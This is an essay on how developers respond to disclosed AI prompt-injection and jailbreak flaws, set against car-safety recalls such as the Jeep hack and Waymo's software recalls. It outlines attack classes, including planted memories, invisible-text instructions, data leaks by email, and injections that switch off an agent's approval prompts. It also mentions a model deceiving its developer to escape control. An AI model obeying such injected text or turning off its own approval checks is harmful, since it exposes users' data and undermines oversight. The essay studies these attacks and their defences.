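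Windsurf, a rival code editor, received reports of flaws from several sources in 2025. Tenable contacted the company on 15 July. Tenable (2025) lists a suggested solution on 5 September and reminders on 2 and 9 October that it would publish on 13 October. Windsurf had not released a fix by then. HiddenLayer (2025), another security firm, wrote to Windsurf on 1 August, got no response and published on 17 October. Between those dates, Rehberger published four posts about Windsurf. If publicity about one flaw made a company more careful with others, Windsurf should have answered HiddenLayer by October. The company may have been overwhelmed by the number of reports, or working on them without saying so.

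### Which came first, the fix or the publication

The table below puts some of these cases in order of whether the fix or the publication came first.

| Product and problem | Private report | Fix or mitigation | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, code execution | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | After the fix |
| Claude Code, data leak | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 August 2025 |
| Amazon Q Developer, code execution | 5 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | August 2025 |
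| Chatbots from four companies, eavesdropping | June 2025 | August to October 2025 | November 2025 |
| ChatGPT, planted memories | May 2024 | September 2024 | 20 September 2024 |
| Codex, settings files | 2 June 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| ChatGPT, leak of past chats | October 2024 | By December 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Codex, permitted websites | 10 June 2025 | None by publication | 2 August 2025 |
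| Devin, several flaws | 6 April 2025 | None by publication | 6 to 8 August 2025 |
| Windsurf, data leak | 1 August 2025 | None known, no reply | 17 October 2025 |
| Gemini models, invisible instructions | 22 February 2024 | None by December 2025 | 15 August 2025 |

In the top six rows, the developer fixed the flaw before it was published, so publication can't have caused the fix, though the expectation of it may have. Project Zero's figures show the same order for many more flaws. In the other five rows, the developer had between seven weeks and eighteen months of private notice but hadn't fixed the flaw by the time it was published. Only one of those five has a recorded fix since.

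No AI case in the table resembles Sprint's rapid block after the Wired article. This may be partly because programmers and security specialists read Rehberger's blog, while Greenberg's stalled Jeep was on the evening news. A blog post may not put enough pressure on a large company to change its plans, so the table doesn't show how an AI developer would respond to a story that frightened the general public.

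The table also suggests that engineering a fix often takes less time than deciding to make one. Cursor, Anthropic and Amazon each produced a fix within a fortnight of the report. Once they had decided to act, AI developers were far faster than most carmakers, mainly because they could change their own servers or send out a software update. The long delays came when the company rejected the report, stopped answering or did not fix the underlying cause. If publicity helps, it probably does so by getting companies to act rather than by making engineers work faster.

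### The reports that nobody hears about

As with the car cases, flaws that are fixed quietly attract less attention than flaws left open, which can make a developer's record look much worse than it is. A hypothetical developer receives 100 reports in a year, fixes 90 promptly and leaves 10 open. If researchers write about 9 of the fixed flaws and 6 of the open ones, the developer will appear to have left 40% of reported flaws open, when the true figure is 10%.

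Developers have probably fixed many flaws without announcing it. Piao and colleagues counted ten vendors with private bounty programmes, whose scope only invited researchers can see, and note that outsiders cannot measure what companies find through their own testing. Even Amazon, which could have taken credit for fixing its flaws, said nothing until October.

Some failures to fix flaws also go unrecorded. A researcher whose report is closed the day it arrives may give up and look elsewhere. Researchers may also protect companies that did nothing by leaving them unnamed. McDonald and Bar Or did not name the providers that refused, and Wu and colleagues withheld the vendors' names to protect users. It isn't clear whether unrecorded fixes or unrecorded failures are more common, though unrecorded fixes seem more likely at large companies with busy bounty programmes.

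Another gap in the record makes publicity look less effective than it is. Finders usually record a flaw's status on the day they publish and have little reason to keep retesting it. The late ChatGPT fix is on record because Rehberger happened to mention it in a talk. Cognition may have fixed Devin a week after his posts, but the posts would still describe the flaw as open. Fixes that follow publication are needed to show that publication works, but they are probably the easiest kind to miss.

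The timelines also omit reports from people who never intended to publish, so they can't show how quickly developers fix flaws when they expect no publicity. Developers could fill this gap by releasing when they received each report, whether they accepted it and when they deployed a fix.

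## A flaw that can be repaired

Pressure can only speed up a repair if one exists at a price the maker will pay. The Jeep flaw easily met this condition. The radio had a port open by mistake that owners had no use for, so Fiat Chrysler and Sprint could block access to it without anyone losing their music, maps or phone calls.

Prompt injection is harder to repair, because the attack comes in through the same channel as the text the product is meant to read. An assistant that summarises email, for example, has to read messages from strangers. Blocking those messages would stop the attack but make the assistant much less useful.

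### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token and repeats this until the answer is complete. In the earlier restaurant example, the user's question and the web page's hidden instruction are both part of that sequence. Training can make the model more likely to follow the user than the web page, but no part of the software enforces this.

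*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older flaw. SQL injection also confuses data with instructions, because a database runs text from a website visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This fixes the whole class of attacks, since it works however the attacker words the text. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote the article, thinks prompt injection may "never be totally mitigated" in the same way, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

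Even when a fix exists for a whole class of flaws, repairs can be slow. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults.

Other official advice in 2026 also assumes that the flaw will remain. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, told organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The NCSC issued its own interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this advice warned organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards and told them to make sure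 they could halt an agent immediately.

Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June. Under a popular rule of thumb, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted material, and a way to send information out. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel finds the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three.

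Some AI companies agree that a complete fix may never come. OpenAI admitted this about prompt injection in December, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and CyberScoop writes that some researchers and AI companies think the same about jailbreaks.

### How much resistance has improved

Developers have nevertheless made successful injections much rarer. The table below shows results for three of Anthropic's Claude models. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder reported the rest.

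| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
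| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, no added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, with safeguards | 0% |

The 57.1% and 0% figures come from different tests, so the drop doesn't measure progress between February and the release of Opus 5. The two Gray Swan results are comparable, and in those the success rate fell by almost two thirds from one model to the next.

Later models have matched or improved on this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an external injection test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also finds the new model more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)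 calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor but gives no figures.

A very low success rate leaves some attacks possible, unlike a closed port. If each browser scenario counts as one trial, no successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers can also try again, or reach many people at once. If a hidden instruction on a popular web page worked on one visit in a thousand, it would succeed about a thousand times in a million visits. This kind of fix is closer to GM's first, unreliable block on its OnStar units than to the closing of the Jeep's port.

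Publicity may have contributed to these gains, even where no single post produced a fix. Years of published attacks could lead researchers to work on the whole class of flaw, and there are small signs of this. David C thanks Rehberger, who published the August 2025 series, for discussions about his article. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, though it doesn't say how many of these came from outsiders' publications.

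But developers also want to sell agents that can browse and spend money, and customers won't trust an agent that a web page can take over. Developers would have had this reason to work on the problem even without publicity. An effect that builds up over years also can't be attributed to one disclosure, and it wouldn't show up in a comparison of report dates and fix dates.

### One case and the whole class

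Meanwhile, companies repair the cases that researchers report. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets businesses build their own agents. On 24 November 2025 the security company Capsule told Microsoft that text entered in an online form could make such an agent send customer data to an outsider. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, 52 days later, and gave it a CVE number.

The patch may have been incomplete. Claw Times, summarising reports by other outlets, later wrote that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking. The article describes a test in which Microsoft's safety system flagged a request as suspicious but the data leaked anyway. It is unclear from the article whether Capsule ran this test before or after the patch, so the test is weak evidence that the patch failed.

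Salesforce's response to flaws in its Agentforce product is a clearer example. In September 2025 another security company, Noma Labs, disclosed an injection flaw, and Salesforce restricted agents to trusted web addresses. According to Claw Times, Capsule then found that an injection could still get data out by email. After the press reported this, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents would now ask a person before taking email actions, unless the customer changed that setting.

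The first change fixes one case. The confirmation step is a mitigation, but it covers more cases, because it could stop an injection nobody has discovered yet if the person checking the email notices something wrong. The press coverage may have prompted one or both changes, or only the announcement.

A developer could therefore fix every reported case within days, and so have an excellent average repair time, but still leave its users exposed to the next case.

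Some flaws that involve a language model can be properly fixed, because the fault lies in how the surrounding program uses the model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collects 41 flaws in open-source software that an attacker could exploit only through a language model. In 20 of them, the program ran code or formulas that the model had written. For each flaw, the researchers identified a version of the software that fixed it.

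The same study gave these flaws to automated repair tools and tested their patches. It used several variants of each attack, so a patch that blocked only the reported version would fail. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of whether the software still worked, but not both. The models behind these tools included GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI has since surpassed, so newer tools may do better. But the result shows how easily a repair can break the product, or leave the flaw open to keep the product working.

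A near-complete fix for the whole class of flaws may be possible if the protection doesn't depend on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found that every defence relying on the model eventually failed, while a fixed check on its output stopped all 15,000 attacks. However, the check only had to detect text already known to be secret, which is much easier than deciding whether an assistant should send a particular email.

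A more general proposal is to give an agent no more authority than the person whose text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do. David C finds this idea attractively simple, but The Record reports that the person who made one such proposal acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### Restricting the feature instead

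One could object that publicity can work without a cure, because it can force a developer to restrict or withdraw a feature. Developers do take such steps. Google withdrew a vulnerable version of Gemini after a private report, and Salesforce added its confirmation step. Sprint's block on the Jeeps was also a restriction, although owners lost nothing by it.

The price still matters. Suppose the invented vendor from earlier has no patch available. It can leave the feature alone, make it ask for confirmation, or switch it off. Asking for confirmation prevents half of the losses but annoys customers, which costs the vendor $1,000 a day. Switching the feature off prevents all of the losses but costs $6,000 a day in lost sales.

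| Invented situation | Daily cost of leaving it alone | Daily cost of asking for confirmation | Daily cost of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw stays private: vendor bears 10% of $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Customers blame the vendor: it bears 40% of $10,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Customers blame the vendor and attackers learn the method: it bears 40% of $40,000 | $16,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |

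The vendor does nothing in the first situation, adds the confirmation step in the second and withdraws the feature only in the third. When no patch exists, mild publicity may change nothing and more pressure leads to harsher restrictions, whereas with the Jeep more pressure could bring the same repair sooner.

Restrictions can also fail. Willison notes that some of the attacks in Rehberger's series changed an agent's settings so it no longer asked for approval.

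### Which flaws stay open

Willison suspects that fixing most of the open flaws would have made the systems much less useful. This supports the idea that whether developers fix a flaw depends partly on how much usefulness they would lose. He offers only an impression and doesn't measure usefulness, but some of the cases fit it well.

Anthropic's two responses are the best comparison because differences between companies can't explain why they differed. The flaw it fixed in Claude Code involved a small set of commands that the tool ran without asking users, and asking about a few more would inconvenience them little. Anthropic addressed the other risk, that an agent could download and run software, only in its documentation. An agent that could never do this would be much less useful. The coding agents Devin and Jules, which both had unfixed flaws when Rehberger published, also fit the pattern,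 since their makers designed them to work for long periods without supervision.

Google's invisible-text weakness fits less well. Removing invisible characters before the text reaches the model would probably inconvenience few people, although some languages and emoji need some of them. Yet Google left the weakness open after publication. OpenAI could similarly have shortened the suggested list of permitted websites for Codex and let users add others they needed.

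The cost of repair therefore probably explains why many of the flaws remain open, but not all of them. Outsiders also judge that cost poorly, as do makers that, like GM with its OnStar units, haven't looked hard for a cheaper repair. Publicity should work best against flaws that are cheap to repair but neglected, because a maker under pressure can fix them quickly.

### Hosted and downloadable models

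A developer that hosts its own model can change it for all users at once, which no car recall achieves. Hosting makes partial repairs more worthwhile, though it can't create a repair where none exists. The developer can add a filter right away, improve it later and remove it if it causes problems.

However, a change to one service doesn't protect everyone who uses the same model. The Decoder explains that the 0% result for Opus 5 holds only with Auto Mode, a pair of safeguards available in products such as Claude Cowork. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A company that builds its own agent on the model without similar protection would be closer to the 3.7% result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects companies that deploy agents to provide some of the protection themselves, by isolating the agents and limiting what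 they can access. Fixing one publicised flaw may therefore require changes at many companies that the publicity didn't name.

Downloadable models are even harder to repair. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can publish a better version and take down the old one, but it can't change or delete copies people already have. Fiat Chrysler knew who owned almost all of its recalled cars, but the developer of a downloadable model usually has no list of users. Many users get the model from someone else, who has often modified it.

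Users who want protection from prompt injection can still update the program that surrounds the model or limit what the model can access. A company that runs a downloadable model as a service can also make these changes for all its customers. But a user who wants to jailbreak the model can keep the old copy, or retrain it to stop refusing, and has no reason to install a safer one.

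## An authority that can order a remedy

Fiat Chrysler never accepted that its cars had a defect, but it recalled them after NHTSA asked. The second condition behind the recall was therefore a public body that could legally require a remedy after a frightening demonstration. Such a body has regulated American carmakers for more than half a century, while AI developers are only starting to face one.

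### From a flaw to a recall

Under US law, a recall depends on finding that a vehicle has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA (2016) explained how it makes these findings in an enforcement bulletin on automated vehicles. A defect can lie in a vehicle's performance, construction, parts, materials or design, and the agency treats software as vehicle equipment. The bulletin isn't binding and came out a year after the Jeep recall, but the court rulings it relies on are decades older.

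NHTSA can show a defect by pointing to a "significant number of failures in normal operation", which may be a small share of the vehicles as long as it isn't trivial. The agency considers how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, how much the part matters to safe driving, and how serious the consequences of failure are. But NHTSA doesn't need a record of failures if engineers already know the cause of the hazard. In its view, software with a known hazard is defective even if it has never failed on the road.

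Risk is a question of future harm. In a 1977 case about General Motors carburettors that could cause engine fires, the court accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be unreasonable. NHTSA also treats some defects as safety-related however few injuries it expects, including any that make a driver lose control.

A regulator could press for a recall with no crash on record because the cause of the Jeep radio's vulnerability was known and Greenberg's drive had shown a driver losing control. The lack of customer complaints therefore mattered little.

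The argument might still have failed in court. Unlike a fire caused by a bad carburettor, a hack requires a criminal, and it's hard to predict how many criminals will attempt one. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA also left detailed guidance on cybersecurity for later, though it maintained that the subject was within its authority.

### Who starts the clock

A maker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of when the maker or the agency determines that the defect is related to safety (*49 C.F.R. Part 573*). Claims Journal described this in 2015 as five days from discovering the flaw, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is. U.S. Code (2015), the statute in force at the time of the Jeep recall, similarly ties the maker's own duty to notify owners to a decision made "in good faith" that a defect affects safety. A company that never makes that decision can argue that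 it never missed the deadline, as Fiat Chrysler in effect did. The regulator can reply that the company should have decided sooner, but that is harder to prove than a missed date.

If the maker won't act, NHTSA can decide for itself whether there is a safety defect. It investigates, reaches an initial decision and tells the maker. According to the official text on GovInfo, it must then let the maker argue that there is no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety, and anyone else with an interest can be heard. If NHTSA still finds a safety defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy.

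NHTSA never needed this procedure for the Jeep. A request was enough, probably because both sides knew an order might follow. The power to order a remedy is a little like Project Zero's publication deadline, in that the threat usually works.

The remedy is free to owners, and Fiat Chrysler also promised to reimburse anyone who had already paid for the repair. The maker must then file eight quarterly progress reports, followed by annual reports for three years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §30118*, a summary of the current statute. Without this reporting requirement, nobody outside Fiat Chrysler would know that it took about a year to reach nine in ten of the recalled cars.

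A maker can accept all these duties without admitting a defect. In its recall report to NHTSA, Fiat Chrysler estimated that 0% of the vehicles had a defect. This probably helped both sides, since the company protected itself against later claims and the agency got its recall within days.

Legal power alone doesn't produce a recall, as the OnStar flaw showed. In 2015 a government inspector had just criticised the agency for responding slowly even to ordinary defects. Ken Westin, a security analyst quoted in Claims Journal, doubted that it had the expertise to oversee cybersecurity. Miller and Valasek had in effect done the difficult part of the investigation for the agency.

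### What changed in the rules for cars

On the day Wired published its article, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have replaced this case-by-case approach with fixed standards. According to National Law Review's *Fiat-Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles In Response to Security Vulnerability* (2015), the bill would have had NHTSA write rules requiring carmakers to isolate critical systems, test their cars by trying to hack them, and equip them to detect and stop attacks. Buyers would have seen a rating of each new car's security.

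One alarming article was enough to get a recall under an existing law, but not to get a new law passed. Congress never passed the senators' bill, and their later versions in 2017 and 2019 also failed. The senators can't have written the original bill in response to the article, since both appeared on the same day, but the publicity gave it as good a start as they could have hoped for.

NHTSA turned to advice instead. In a joint notice in March 2016, it and the FBI told drivers how to protect themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary, *NHTSA Addresses Hacking and Cybersecurity*, points out that the agencies asked nothing similar of the industry and praised the carmakers' new centre for sharing threat information. NHTSA published best practices for vehicle cybersecurity that October and revised them in 2022, but carmakers don't have to follow them.

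The binding rule is UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020. Before a carmaker can get approval to sell a new vehicle type, it must show that it can manage cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life. It has to watch for new vulnerabilities, respond to them within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. In the European Union, the rule has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States isn't a party to the underlying agreement and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles.

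Regulation 155 requires carmakers to deal with vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so a demonstrated flaw matters even if nobody has been hurt. A European authority can also withhold approval, which gives it some power over a carmaker before any flaw becomes widely known.

### Who could order an AI developer to act

The European Commission has the power most like NHTSA's. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the developer of a general-purpose AI model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine developers that don't comply. It has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

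A demonstration without an injury could start this process but not finish it, because the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The office can also begin with a structured dialogue, which lets a developer offer a remedy voluntarily, as Fiat Chrysler did.

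Most of the flaws researchers have publicised would be unlikely to meet that standard. An injection that makes one company's email assistant leak a customer's messages is serious for the customer but hardly a risk to the whole European Union. Article 93 also applies to the model, while the fault often lies in the product built on it. A weakness in a widely used model, such as Gemini following instructions in invisible text, would be more likely to qualify. There is no public sign that the Commission has had any model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

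The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must resist attacks, and a developer with reason to think that its system falls short must correct it or take it off the market. A demonstrated flaw could be enough to trigger that duty, whereas the duty to report a serious incident requires actual harm. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The high-risk duties mostly don't cover ordinary assistants and coding agents.

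The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software, including AI tools that people install. Since 11 September 2026, a maker has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these duties, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw without the owner's permission. Nearly all of the AI flaws in Rehberger's August 2025 series would have gone unreported unless someone else had exploited them. The reports go to public authorities in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how often makers have filed one.

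From December 2027, that Act will also require makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and allow authorities to order a product's withdrawal or recall over a significant cybersecurity risk. This would be a closer match to the Jeep recall than Article 93, because an authority could act on a security flaw in a particular product before anyone exploited it. But a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers may fall outside the Act.

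California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak shown on stage wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office can't order a developer to fix a flaw.

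New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar to the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What it can require | Is a demonstrated flaw without injury enough? | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Only if an evaluation finds a serious systemic risk | None known |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Correct or withdraw a system, report incidents | For correction, yes; for incident reports, no | Not yet in force |
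| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report exploited flaws and tell users | No | Reports are confidential |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | No, except for some deception by a model | First public summary due in 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report safety incidents | As in California | Not yet in force |

A researcher who publishes a prompt injection in December 2026 therefore can't count on any of these authorities to force a repair. The laws already in force mostly require developers to report harm after it happens, whereas NHTSA could ask for a recall before any harm occurred.

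### Recalls of driving software

Recall law already applies to one kind of AI system. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has recalled its driving software several times in the past year. These recalls show how the law handles AI that usually works but sometimes fails. None of them involved an attacker, so they aren't evidence of how the law would handle a prompt injection.

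In September 2025 some Waymo cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The software was already designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then incorrectly determined that some cars waiting for a school bus were in its way, and those cars drove on.

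Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report about one of the cars. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and every affected car had the new software by 17 November. A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as schools in Austin had requested. On 2 December Waymo decided to recall all 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected to the behaviour, but no collisions.

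As with the Jeep, the fix came before the recall, so the recall can't have sped up the repair, though the investigation may have. The recall did create a public record, because Waymo had to give the date of the first known event, the date it approved the fix and the dates the fix reached its cars. Researchers who study flaws in chatbots can rarely get these dates from developers.

Deployment took 12 days, compared with at least a year for the Jeep, because Waymo owns its cars and can update them all itself without notifying other owners. A developer that hosts its own chatbot could do the same.

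Waymo's other recent recalls followed the same order, as the table shows. The table's figures come from Waymo's own reports, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Problem | Vehicles | Collisions on record | Change to the cars | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
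| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | None | Fix, 5 to 17 November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | None; one empty car met floodwater | Restriction, 20 April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None | Freeway trips stopped, November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Misreading police directions at junctions | 4,488 | One | Fix completed 6 November 2026 | November 2026 |

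The flood recall is the most useful of these for thinking about prompt injection, because Waymo had no fix. One empty car had slowed but not stopped for deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on the same day the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, and that it decided on a recall four days later. In its reply, NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report. A recall can therefore begin with a mitigation while the regulator keeps asking for the fix.

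A recall can also fail to solve the problem. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Between 1 October and 9 November, there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless trips there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips across the country, and the second recall came later that week.

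The ban changed the cars' behaviour faster than either recall did. A robotaxi company needs the state's permission to operate, and the state can withdraw that permission without first proving a defect. AI developers generally don't need permission to release a chatbot or a coding agent, so a regulator has to rely on slower methods.

Waymo's school-bus remedy is also in doubt. Schools in Austin told NHTSA about five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the company finished updating its cars. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since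 March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). If so, later updates may have worked where the recall update didn't. Either way, a regulator was still checking the remedy a year later, which people who find AI flaws seldom do.

A Tesla case is the closest parallel to a staged demonstration. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, with no crashes or injuries on record. The agency may still reject the petition, but one outsider with videos obliged it to consider the matter. The researchers who waited months for a reply from an AI developer had no similar option.

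### A defect in something that fails at some rate

The main argument against copying this approach is that "defect" is hard to define for a system that is bound to fail sometimes. While a radio port is either open or closed, a language model might resist an injection 99 times and follow it the hundredth, with no change to the software.

Both of NHTSA's ways of finding a defect are hard to apply to prompt injection. Its cause is known, since models don't reliably separate instructions from data. If a known cause is enough to establish a defect, every assistant that reads outside text is defective, and a regulator would have to recall all of them or ignore its own rule.

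Counting failures doesn't give a clear answer either. Suppose injections succeed 1% of the time against a popular assistant that faces 50,000 attempts a month, and 4% of the time against a rival that faces 5,000. The popular assistant has 500 failures a month and the rival has 200. A regulator that compares rates would recall the rival, while one that counts failures would recall the popular assistant. The rate also depends on the attackers, so an acceptable product could become defective within a day if someone publishes a better attack.

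Vehicle law has already dealt with some of this. NHTSA cited the researchers' coming publication as one reason the Jeep flaw was an unreasonable risk, so it accepted that a product can become more dangerous without changing. Each Waymo recall names a particular behaviour in particular circumstances as the defect, rather than imperfect driving in general. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by asking whether an assistant sends private files to an address it found on a web page.

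Defining a defect too narrowly can leave part of the danger in place. In its recall report, Waymo defined the school bus defect by its cause, which was software wrongly determining that the car was blocking the bus, and counted 12 citations. The schools counted every car that passed a stopped bus, and recorded 19 incidents in Austin alone. These figures measure different things, but a company can remove the cause it has identified and still have cars that don't stop for children. Similarly, an AI developer that defined a flaw as one attack could block that attack and leave the system open to others.

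A baseline would help, and human drivers provide one for cars. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. An assistant that reads a thousand web pages an hour has no obvious human equivalent, so a regulator would probably have to compare it with rival products. That could expose a developer that is much worse than the rest, but it would not address a weakness they all share.

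Vehicle law counts more failures caused by misuse as defects than AI developers do. A failure caused by an owner's abuse of the vehicle can be a defect if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the abuse. By that standard, a developer couldn't dismiss every jailbreak just because the user caused it. The comparison is limited, because the courts had in mind owners who neglect maintenance, not owners who work hard to defeat a safety feature.

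These difficulties are a good reason not to order a recall automatically whenever someone demonstrates an injection, but a weaker reason to do without a regulator that can investigate a flaw, publish the dates and check the repair a year later. NHTSA did these things for Waymo's school-bus failures without deciding how often a robotaxi may fail. But NHTSA could more easily choose which failures to pursue, because a car that ignores a stopped school bus can kill a child.

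## Harm the public can see and the developer pays for

A maker may fix a flaw even where no regulator can order it to, because leaving the flaw open is expensive. This requires that outsiders understand the harm, or they won't complain, and that the maker bear some of the cost, or it can ignore the complaints. These two requirements together are the third condition behind the Jeep recall.

The harm was easy to understand. Fortune (2015) described how the Jeep lost power and a lorry bore down on it. Claims Journal credits the demonstration with changing the company's position, but that is a reporter's interpretation, and the company also had a less public reason to give in.

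### The $105 million penalty

When the article came out, Fiat Chrysler was close to settling a much larger dispute with NHTSA. On 2 July the agency had held a public hearing on the company's handling of 23 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015). Fiat Chrysler Automobiles' *Form 6-K* (2015), an investor filing, contains the settlement. NHTSA's head and the company's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, signed it on 24 July, the day after the company filed the Jeep recall.

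The hack didn't cause the fine, although Scientific American presented the fine and the recall as parts of one crackdown. The hearing took place almost three weeks before Wired publicised the hack, and the Jeep recall isn't among the 23 recalls listed in the settlement. However, the coming fine may have helped to cause the recall.

Of the $105 million headline fine, the company paid $70 million in cash. It had to spend another $20 million on safety outreach and on getting more recalled cars repaired, and it owed the remaining $15 million only if it broke the terms of the consent order. According to National Law Review's *NHTSA Announces Record Setting Civil Penalty in Consent Order With Chrysler* (2015), NHTSA reached the total by combining three series of violations at the legal maximum of $35 million each. If NHTSA had also proved that the company reported the Jeep flaw late, a fourth series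 might have added up to $35 million, or about $25 for each recalled vehicle, which a company of that size could have afforded.

The other terms were probably more persuasive. An independent monitor would watch the company's recalls for three years. For at least the first year, company staff would meet NHTSA every month to discuss possible safety defects and new service bulletins to dealers. The company had first released the Jeep update through such a bulletin. It also agreed not to put off a recall meeting just because it hadn't found the precise cause of a defect. That fits poorly with its defence of the Jeep delay, that it hadn't known the "precise means" of the attack before July. In the week it signed these terms, the company had little to gain from arguing that a hackable radio was not a defect.

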